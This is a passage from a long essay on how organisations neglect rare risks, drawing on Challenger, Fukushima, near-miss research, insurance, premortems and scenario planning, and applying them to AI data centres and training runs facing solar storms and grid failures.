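NASA also had a history of distrusting such figures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". During the Apollo programme, one analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped numerical risk assessment because he thought the numbers could do lasting harm. Apollo then went far better than the analysis implied, which helped to discredit more accurate estimates.

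Without trusted probabilities, officials took the damage as a sign of safety. Gas had eroded one O-ring to a third of its radius, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load.

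NASA also loosened its rules. At first, it let an engine run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. It later set the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which inspectors had found cracks up to then. Later experiments showed some cracks at 1,150 seconds.

### How the damage became normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people who were neither careless nor dishonest came to accept flight damage. The flight after a damaged one often came back with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Unusually bad damage seemed like a one-off, and damage that kept recurring began to look normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

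Formal, adversarial reviews before each launch did not stop NASA from accepting the erosion. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their data, so each early judgement that erosion was acceptable became the starting point for everyone above. Nobody hid the problem, but its seriousness was obscured as information moved up the hierarchy, an effect Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". NASA did halt flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay launches to analyse ambiguous ones, partly because meeting deadlines helped secure its annual funding from Congress.

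Engineers objected to launching Challenger in cold weather. They had too little data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*. In effect, they had to prove that the flight was unsafe, although a safety review should require proof that a flight is safe.

Feynman suspected that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, either to impress others or to reassure themselves. Vaughan blames a system of beliefs and pressures that managers and engineers shared. If Feynman is right, better managers might be enough to prevent another accident. After the Challenger accident, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and tightened its procedures. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a very similar sequence of events, having accepted damage from falling foam for years. This favours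 Vaughan's account. The board that investigated Columbia agreed with her, but she worked on its staff, so its agreement is not independent evidence. NASA also never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the Challenger commission had asked for, so the commission's remedy was not fully tested.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA reassessment, concludes that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the two accidents. The shuttle programme's manager at the time of the reassessment said that nobody could have known the real risk in the early years, according to the website collectSPACE. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Although nobody could have known the exact risk early on, the range safety officer's count pointed to a figure far closer to 1 in 68 than 1 in 100,000 was.

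### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had a series of estimates, each higher than the last.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | A reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |
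| 2008 | A great earthquake of 1896, moved south to Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2011 | The actual flood around reactors 1 to 4 | About 11.5 to 15.5 m |

The highest estimate was based on a government committee's assessment from July 2002. Three great tsunami earthquakes had struck along the Japan Trench, off Japan's Pacific coast, in about 400 years. At that rate, the chance of another within 30 years is about 20%. The committee judged that the next one could strike anywhere along the trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. It put the chance for any one stretch at about 6%.

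The ground around the four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, so a 15.7-metre wave would flood them. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars, and taken about four years. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to examine the assumption behind the wave estimate first. TEPCO built no new defences while it waited. It told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011. Four days later the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment they supplied, and three reactors melted down.

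Asking for a second opinion was defensible, because experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could begin off the coast of Fukushima, but doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend. Farther down the coast at Tokai, another company, Japan Atomic Power, had acted on a new estimate from the local prefecture and raised the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. One of three backup generators still failed because workers had not finished sealing the wall, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

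TEPCO's reform task force admitted in October 2012 that the company had feared new safety measures might suggest to local people and courts that the existing plant was unsafe. An organisation that has already promised safety can therefore lose credibility by making an upgrade, in addition to paying for its construction.

The 15.7-metre estimate may have been less useful than it looks in hindsight. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable, partly because the real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction, so a wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept it out. A dissenting judge argued that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. Waterproofing would have depended less on predicting the wave correctly.

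### Near misses that look like successes

The O-rings that eroded but held were near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a disaster. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager whose mission was a near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

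In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a mission. They gave everyone the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often. The danger felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Repeating the correct probability to them may therefore have little effect.

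Sometimes a good outcome is evidence of safety. An operator whose generators have powered a site through ten grid failures, with days of fuel left each time, has reason to trust them. But if the grid came back an hour before the fuel ran out, the operator was lucky. The log may record both cases as outages without loss of service. Similarly, after the Virginia grid disturbance of July 2024, each data centre's own records would have shown a successful switch to backup power.

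*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Managers may have some influence over how people see near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. The study drew on past projects, so it can't rule out that projects whose leaders stressed safety differed in other ways.

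### Who pays for the loss

An organisation that judges a risk correctly may still do better by ignoring it if others would bear most of the loss. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts rated users and the public as the most vulnerable but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer who slows down for safety is at a competitive disadvantage, while others get most of the benefits.

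For example, an operator could protect a new site from a severe external shock for $30 million, but the work would delay the opening and lose the operator $20 million of profit to a rival. Without protection, the shock would cost the operator $1 billion and customers and the public $3 billion. Protection would prevent the whole $4 billion loss.

The operator compares the $50 million cost of protection with its own expected loss, so protection pays only if the chance of the shock is above 5%. Society compares only $30 million with the full expected loss, because the other $20 million moves from one company to another, provided that the rival serves the customers equally well. For society, protection is worthwhile if the chance of the shock is above 0.75%.

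| Chance of the shock in five years | Operator's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Going without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | $20 million | Sound for the operator and the public |
| 3% | $30 million | $120 million | Sound for the operator, poor for the public |
| 6% | $60 million | $240 million | Poor for both |

The first and last rows match the ends of the plausible range for an 1859-class storm. The chance of loss at a given site is lower, because many such storms would leave it unharmed, but whether neglect is reasonable can depend solely on where in that range the storm's probability lies.

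A rule that made every operator buy protection would remove the $20 million penalty and lower the operator's threshold from 5% to 3%. Contracts could close more of the gap if they made operators compensate customers in full, but they rarely do. Amazon's standard agreement for its virtual servers offers credits worth at most the month's bill and excludes outages caused by events beyond the company's reasonable control. Customers could instead pay extra for a well-protected site, but in a year without a shock, a protected site has the same record as an unprotected one.

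Fukushima does not fit this explanation well. TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident. A 6% chance of losing all of that in 30 years is an expected loss of about ¥200 billion, more than the tens of billions that a wall would have cost. A manager who thought the estimate had only a 50% chance of being right would still have expected to lose about ¥100 billion. The calculation assumes that the wall would have worked and that any such earthquake would have ruined the company, and it overstates the case for the wall if either assumption is wrong. Still, neglecting the risk may well have been a poor choice for TEPCO's shareholders, and it was certainly worse for the public. In 2023 the government put the cost of the disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, about seven times the company's value before the accident.

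### What insurance can correct

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly premium. If the insurer charges less for a protected site, the operator has a reason to invest in protection even in quiet years. Public liability cover must also be large enough to pay for the possible damage. Japanese law required ¥120 billion of cover for a plant like Fukushima Daiichi, about 0.5% of the eventual cost.

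Insurers can pay claims because most losses do not happen together. With 10,000 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year, an insurer expects to pay $1 billion a year and will rarely pay more than $1.3 billion. If instead one storm hit all the clients once a century, the average would still be $1 billion a year, but the insurer would owe $100 billion at once, as if it had insured a single enormous site. It would have to hold far more capital and charge clients for it, and it might still fail when they needed it.

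Solar storms have this problem, and *Insuring Solar Storms*, by the actuaries Rico and Cheeppensuk, describes several others. The insurance industry has no standard model for calculating the losses. Property policies usually pay for lost business only after physical damage to the insured premises, so the owner of an undamaged data centre might get little or nothing if the grid fails. Some policies also cover outside power failures, but they cap the payment.

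The actuaries suggest parametric insurance, which pays when a measured index reaches an agreed level. One version would pay when Kp, a planet-wide index of magnetic disturbance that runs from 0 to 9, is at least 3 but below 9. It would cover disturbances below 5, which American forecasters don't class as storms, but protect the insurer by excluding the strongest storms, which the operator has most reason to insure against. Another version would pay in full at 7 but only half from 8 upwards. A planet-wide index also doesn't reflect local rock and power lines. Rico works in this market at the broker Aon, which may explain the article's confident claim that insurers can manage the risk.

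Governments can cover the largest losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. This makes insurance available, but the operator's premium again understates the risk because taxpayers bear part of it.

### What published documents mention

If AI companies neglect external shocks, their public documents might show it. Company filings, safety frameworks and expert surveys do leave out some of these shocks, but each document's purpose explains many of the omissions.

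In its annual report for 2024, Amazon warned investors that natural disasters, extreme weather, terrorist attacks, armed hostilities and energy shortages could interrupt its systems. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave a similar list that included power loss and sabotage. Both companies admitted that some of their systems were not fully redundant. Neither list includes solar storms or a fault shared by many chips. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that all its graphics processors came from Nvidia. This creates a supply risk and means that one design flaw could affect them all.

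These warnings give no probabilities, test results or budgets for the hazards they list. American securities rules require companies to describe material risks but not to measure them, and lawyers have good reason to list too many. Amazon had listed armed hostilities before drones hit its Gulf data centres, but a hazard's presence on the list is weak evidence that anyone planned for it.

Developers write safety frameworks mainly to limit the harm their models might cause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same general aim. The risk of a storm shutting down a model belongs in a business-continuity plan, which companies rarely publish.

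The survey by Saeri and colleagues also concerns harm from AI. Its 24 risks come from a review of 74 earlier frameworks. None of the risk definitions mentions any of the four hazards in the table below. The closest definition covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. Loss of electricity appears only in the scale for rating harm, where a blackout across several cities counts as severe.

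| Hazard | Amazon and Alphabet, lists for 2024 | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Not named | Not a tracked category | Not in the 24 definitions |
| Physical attack on data centres | Named | Not a tracked category | Not in the 24 definitions |
| Grid failure | Named as power loss or energy shortages | Not a tracked category | Only as a measure of harm |
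| Faults shared by many chips | Not named | Not a tracked category | Not in the 24 definitions |
| Probability, test or spending for these hazards | None in the lists | None in the tracked categories | None, although all 24 AI risks have probabilities |

The experts rated infrastructure providers, including cloud companies, as the group least vulnerable to harm from AI. The rating does not measure whether data centres can withstand storms or attacks. The survey also ended in November 2025, before the strikes in the Gulf.

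None of this proves neglect, since any of these companies may have detailed internal plans for every hazard in the table. But customers, insurers and regulators can't tell from these documents which companies have such plans, so operators get little commercial reward for preparing well.

### The case for leaving risks out

Managers can't prepare for everything, and most of the wild cards on any long list will not happen while they are in charge. If a list has 100 independent risks, each with a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, there is a 61% chance that none of them will. If each would cost $100 million and preparing for each costs $2 million, full preparation costs $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so the manager should ignore most of the list. A single measure that halved the loss from all 100 would still be worth buying for $20 million, because it would save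 $25 million on average.

The famous cases are also an unfair test of organisations, just as outages are an unfair test of designers, because nobody holds an inquiry when engineers set aside an alarming calculation and no disaster follows.

Successful precautions are hard to tell from wasted ones. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Critics noted that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries benefited from software that others had already repaired. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where an unrepaired hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. The repairs to critical systems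 were probably necessary, while some of the other spending probably went on faults that staff could have fixed when they appeared.

The year-2000 problem was also easier to plan for than a wild card. Everyone knew the date, and engineers could test a computer by setting its clock forward. A manager who pays for protection against a solar storm may retire without learning whether it would have worked, and in every year without a storm, colleagues who wanted to spend the money elsewhere will seem to have been right.

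Accepting a known risk can therefore be reasonable, provided that the organisation records what would make it reconsider and who would decide. TEPCO commissioned a study but set no date by which it would act without the results. NASA required that the O-rings not erode but, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, waived the requirement instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

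## Scenario planning and premortems

Scenario planning and premortems are two ways to question a plan before anything has gone wrong. In scenario planning, an organisation works out several different futures in detail and checks the plan against each. In a premortem, a team supposes that the plan has already failed and explains why. Both methods seem good at identifying neglected dangers. There is much less evidence that they make people's probability estimates more accurate or lead organisations to change their plans.

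### From a decision to the signs to watch

Scenario planning starts with a decision. Suppose an AI company must choose between putting all its new chips in one region and splitting them between two. The team picks a period long enough to see the effects of the choice, perhaps five years, and lists the outside forces that would affect the result, from electricity prices to export rules. It then separates the fairly predictable forces from the uncertain ones.

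In the most common version, the team picks the two most important uncertainties and gives each two possible outcomes. For example, chips may be plentiful or scarce and electricity ample or rationed, which gives four futures. The team writes a short history of how each future came about and works out how both plans would fare. Splitting the chips might cost slightly more in most of these futures but keep the company running if one region rations power. Finally, the team lists early signs of each future, such as a grid operator refusing new connections, and decides who will watch for them.

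Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, developed scenario planning for the military in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous. Shell's first scenarios mostly combined high and low values of obvious uncertainties, and its planner Pierre Wack found them of little use for decisions. By 1972 his team could tell managers that a sharp rise in the oil price was likely, because several large exporters could not usefully spend more income and so had little reason to keep raising output. After the embargo of October 1973, the price roughly quadrupled within months.

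Management writers often credit the scenarios with helping Shell adjust faster than its rivals, but Shell is only one example, and the example became famous because the scenario came true. Wack wrote in 1985 that at first no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the scenarios.

### Adding wild cards

Forces such as chip supply usually change over years, so all four futures in a grid built on them may leave out a sudden shock. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article from an Australian defence think tank, argues that grids of four futures suit trends over 10 to 20 years but have limited value for nearer-term decisions. It suggests wild cards such as a solar flare that disables satellites and telecommunications.

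A team can generate candidate scenarios by asking what could disable each layer its system depends on. Inviting outsiders, such as a geophysicist or an insurer, helps.

The team should then screen the list by effect before considering probability. Published estimates of the chance of an 1859-class solar storm differ by a factor of more than 30, while the effects of three weeks without electricity are comparatively easy to work out. Screening by effect also shortens the list, because a solar storm, an ice storm, a cyber-attack and an attack on substations can all cause the same outage. One plan can cover them all, and their combined chance may justify preparations that no single cause would. The team can also drop events whose outcome it could not change.

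The team traces the consequences of each remaining event, looks for early signs (futurists call them weak signals) and revises the plan. It should test each wild card in more than one of the four futures, because losing a site for three weeks is much worse when chips are scarce and nobody has any to rent. When the operator decides what to spend, it has to consider probability again, or it will spend the budget on the most frightening event.

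The Strategist also recommends asking what one would regret not having done. A measure that makes sense under many different wild cards is probably worth taking even if nobody can say which will happen. But the article concedes that long-term precautions often lose out to short-term goals. It notes that governments had considered the possibility of a new land war in Europe before 2022, yet their defence reviews did not provide enough resources to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

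### A three-week power cut during a training run

Suppose a company is 40 days into a 90-day training run at a 100-megawatt site when the regional grid fails for three weeks. The site has 1.2 million litres of diesel, enough for 48 hours at full load.

The operator must make the most important decision within hours. If it saves the state of the run and shuts down the accelerators immediately, the site might need only 5 megawatts for storage, networking and basic cooling, and the fuel would last 40 days. If it keeps training for 36 hours in the hope that the grid will return, it will have 300,000 litres left, enough for ten days at the lower load, and the site would lose power about halfway through the outage. The person on duty therefore needs the authority to stop an expensive run before anyone knows how long the outage will last.

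Moving the run elsewhere depends more on finding chips than on transferring data. With a common training method, the saved state takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A 10-gigabit link could carry that in a little over three hours if the network stayed up. But other companies from the blacked-out region would also be looking for spare chips, and user requests rerouted to the operator's other sites would be taking up some of the capacity there.

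When the grid returns, its operator may insist that large sites reconnect in stages. That and replacing parts that fail on restarting might take a week, in which case the run resumes on day 68 and ends on day 118. If the company has leased the chips only until day 100, it loses them with 18 days of training still to do. A planner who had written only "three weeks' delay" would have missed the end of the lease.

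| Early sign | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Forecasters warn of a severe solar storm | Copy the state of the run to another region and fill the tanks |
| The grid operator declares an emergency | Save the state more often and confirm who can stop the run |
| The power has been out for two hours and nobody can say when it will return | Stop training and cut the load to 5 megawatts |

The revised plan would include these actions, along with a daily copy of the run kept on a different power grid and an option to extend the lease. Most of these measures are cheap and would also help after a fire or a cyber-attack. Keeping a second cluster idle in case of a power cut is much harder to justify and needs a cost-benefit analysis.

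### What a premortem adds

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article. Collins describes the usual steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. The team members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason is on a shared list. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because people write before anyone speaks, a junior engineer can record a worry about the lease before a senior colleague can dismiss it.

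Advocates often say that a premortem makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein's article described the paper as showing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins compares this with the original and finds that people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might. The researchers counted the reasons without judging their quality, so the extra ones may not have been useful.

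Theory offers a possible reason the exercise might help. *Prototypical prospection*, a 2012 psychology paper, proposes that people imagine future events as more typical of their kind than past ones, partly because real history constrains how they picture the past. If so, looking back on a failure might bring out unusual causes that looking forward would miss. However, the past in a premortem is imagined, so no real history constrains it and the effect may not carry over.

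Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five approaches. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so the study can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate or the recovery justified.

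A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to testing accuracy. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a real past project: adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and improve the plan, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges who did not know which method a team had used more often rated the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible, and rated their changes to the plan as better. The premortem teams also found more of the serious problems that had been missed in the original project. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only about 20 teams, but the experiment is the best evidence that premortems help people find dangers they would otherwise overlook.

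It is less clear that a premortem works better than other ways of asking about failure. When 72 people assessed a plan for an engineering task, those who used a premortem found no more reasons for failure, and no more solutions, than those who imagined a worst case. In a later comparison with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In short field exercises, army cadets committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with the standard military method and took no longer, but only 52 cadets took part.

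Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina and judged the technique much better at identifying risks. The site's enthusiasm for premortems had prompted the review, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

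Teams can identify a risk in a premortem and still not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total through the first part of a year-long project. The teams named an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs.

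Gandhi (2021) found that, compared with imagining success, a premortem reduced overconfidence but made no difference to whether people took action to improve their results. The four studies had 937, 708, 615 and 85 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem also worsened attribution bias, the tendency to explain results in a self-serving way. This may be because people who have listed reasons for failure in advance have excuses ready when they fail. These findings are a reason for companies to give every serious item on a premortem list an owner and a date.

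### Whether scenarios correct overconfidence

Working through several possible futures should reduce overprecision, because people find it harder to feel certain of one estimate after explaining how others could be right. Experiments partly support this.

In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Their ranges generally widened after they worked with scenarios. Extreme scenarios could narrow them, perhaps because students who found a story unbelievable returned to their first opinion with more conviction. Sceptical engineers may react the same way, so a power cut that starts with a familiar fault may broaden their thinking more than one that starts with the largest solar storm in history.

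In a 1996 forecasting experiment, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek measured how confident people said they were in their forecasts and how wide a range they gave, two things that people often treat as one. Reading scenarios raised stated confidence, and reading several different scenarios also led people to give wider ranges. These results are consistent, because a wider range deserves more confidence. But a manager who hears only that a forecaster is more confident would misjudge how much uncertainty remains.

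In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced a different bias, framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Reducing this bias helps people make decisions, but the result is little evidence of whether their ranges are wide enough.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals instead of students. In field experiments published in 2015, transport experts judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. They came to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had read and less if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they preferred more flexible options. Their confidence did not fall overall, but flexibility is still useful against rare shocks.

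None of these experiments followed rare events for long enough to compare people's ranges with what happened, so the wider ranges could still be too narrow or too wide. Some widening is probably an improvement, because most people's ranges start out too narrow. The software professionals whose 90% ranges initially contained the true value 64% of the time would have needed ranges about 80% wider to reach 90%, assuming their errors followed a bell curve.

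### Why a good story seems more likely

The main danger of scenarios is that a vivid story feels more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. Any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America, so it cannot be more likely.

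Experts made this error too. Professional forecasters put the chance of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. A separate group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to imagine.

A scenario is usually a chain of such steps. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 17% chance of happening, even though each step seems likely. For the training run, a three-week power cut from any cause must be at least as likely as one from a solar storm that ruins transformers near Richmond.

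Imagining many futures can also raise the probabilities people assign to all of them. When the political scientist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts were affected most. Planners can catch this error by adding up the probabilities, and can limit the influence of vivid details by estimating an event's probability before anyone writes a scenario about it.

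Schoemaker argued that scenario planning uses this error to offset people's overconfidence in the future they expect, by making neglected futures feel likely enough to take seriously. The two errors may offset each other enough to start a discussion, but they are much less likely to cancel out exactly, so a probability given just after hearing a gripping scenario is a poor basis for a budget.

### Stories first, then underwriters

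*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that different people write a scenario and estimate its probability. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the insurance specialists who assess and price risks, then estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for past events, publishes a summary for decision-makers, and starts on another scenario. The paper deals with catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, such as a terrorist using a model to make a nerve agent, but the same procedure could cover shocks to the systems AI depends on.

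Each story must specify a sequence of events, the people and machines involved, what they do, and the context. To be useful for prevention, it also needs a turning point where a different action would have avoided the loss. In the power-cut example, the decision to keep training for 36 hours would be such a point.

The mathematical model sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. The imagined ones correspond to wild cards and the unimagined ones to black swans. Writing a new story moves an event from unimagined to imagined. For each type of risk, the running total of gains and losses up to time t is

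X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The term αt is a steady trend, and σw(t) is small random variation around it. N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. This is a simple case of a Lévy process, in which sudden jumps can be analysed separately from gradual change. Carpenter and colleagues study only the jumps. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. The variance of the yearly loss is λ(s² + ξ²), where s is the standard deviation of the loss from a single catastrophe.

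Suppose underwriters estimate that a three-week outage has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Even if every outage cost exactly $500 million, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be about $71 million, because most years cost nothing and a rare one costs fifty times the average. A decision-maker who saw only the $10 million would have little idea of the risk.

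The model then compares this process with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices an imagined one only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π)λξ

If π is 20%, the analyst counts $2 million of the $10 million and misses the other $8 million.

However, "too low" here means lower than the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. The model assumes but can't show that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero and that the other analyst cannot produce a better figure. If the real chance of the outage were 0.1% a year, the true expected loss would be $0.5 million. The underwriters would be wrong by $9.5 million, and an analyst who had never thought of the outage would be wrong by only $0.5 million. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, but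 in this example it makes the estimate worse.

The scenario writers and the underwriters work separately because people who have spent weeks inventing a catastrophe may overestimate its chance. Carpenter and colleagues consider a regulator who bans or delays a technology once its estimated losses pass a "red line". A frightening enough story could wrongly push the estimate over that line. Sceptical underwriters prevent this if the probability they assign falls fast enough as the losses in the story grow. If they are as anxious as the writers, separating the groups doesn't help, and the process can raise a false alarm that an analyst who never speculated would have avoided.

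Separation also doesn't prevent a vivid story from influencing the underwriters, because they still have to read it. The chance of any story happening exactly as written is close to zero, so the underwriters need to estimate the chance of the whole class of similar events, without counting two stories about much the same outage as separate risks. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an underwriter needs.

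The basic model also assumes that one catastrophe does not make the next more likely. Its designers acknowledge that real attacks can come in series and that damage can spread from power grids to transport and finance, and they say the model can be modified to account for this. The modification would matter to an AI operator, because Bahrain and the UAE each lost a second data-centre zone.

They also give a rule for when to stop. Another round is worthwhile if a better estimate, any new safeguards it suggests and the options it keeps open are together worth more than the resources it uses. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because planners can't know what they will learn from the next story before writing it.

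*Dark Speculation* reports no trial of the full process. Its closest precedent is a yearly request for data under the American government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a wind from the south-west. Insurers therefore had to estimate the losses from an event that has never happened, but not its probability, which is the harder half of the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest trying the process as the best way to find out whether it has any value.

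### Outside shocks in published AI scenarios

Several groups have published scenarios for AI itself, and policymakers use them to test their plans. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, completed one of the most systematic sets, *The future of AI*, in April 2025. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, range from a plateau in AI's abilities to an arms race between the United States and China.

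The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could shape AI's future, including a loss of chips from Taiwan and a global economic crisis. It then chose nine core factors, such as whether AI can automate its own research, and left out both shocks because it saw them as causes acting through other factors. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, which the team reduced to about ten by discarding those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of scenarios, but planners concerned with common-cause failure need to see the causes that act through many factors at once. The published list of factors includes neither a severe solar storm nor a long grid failure, although the team cites a RAND project as a model for testing AI's progress against external shocks.

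The stories do include some shocks. In the Hot War ending, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of computing power. A trade war and a likely American recession are the background to the plateau scenario, and one of its endings includes a wave of AI-assisted cyber-attacks. These are all conflicts or economic troubles, and the invasion and cyber-attacks result from the AI developments in the stories. The stories include no outside shock comparable to the solar storm of 1859.

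AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, tells a single month-by-month story with two possible endings. It includes the theft of an AI model and cyber-attacks between the United States and China, and its characters consider the use of force. But no natural disaster, long blackout or blockade of Taiwan interrupts the growth in computing. The forecast published with the story does make some allowance for outside events, because its contributors gave later dates for key advances when they considered factors beyond their models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

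How much it matters to leave a shock out of a forecast depends mostly on how long the shock would last. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the computing power used for the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year at first, and more slowly later. It takes one of its upper limits for 2030 from a projection that assumes no major disruption. If computing power triples every year, a three-week halt in growth leaves it about 6% below the original path once growth resumes at the old pace. That gap is far smaller than the other uncertainties, so a forecaster can reasonably ignore such an outage, even though it could ruin one company's training run. A blockade that stopped growth for two years would leave computing power at a ninth of the projected level.

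Leaving out the blockade also makes long delays seem much too unlikely, though it hardly changes the middle of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2030 if chips keep flowing, and a 10% chance if a blockade stops them. With a 15% chance of a blockade, the overall chance is 44%, not very different from 50%. But suppose the chance that AI still hasn't reached the milestone by 2035 is 10% without a blockade and 50% with one. The overall chance of that long delay is then 16%, which is 60% higher than in the forecast without the shock.

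The Centre for Future Generations gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, so it makes no numerical error of this kind. But a policymaker could make the error by treating the ten endings as the full range of futures and testing a plan only against them, without asking how it would work if supplies of chips or electricity stopped for a reason unrelated to AI.

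## Stress tests, failure drills and how much protection to buy

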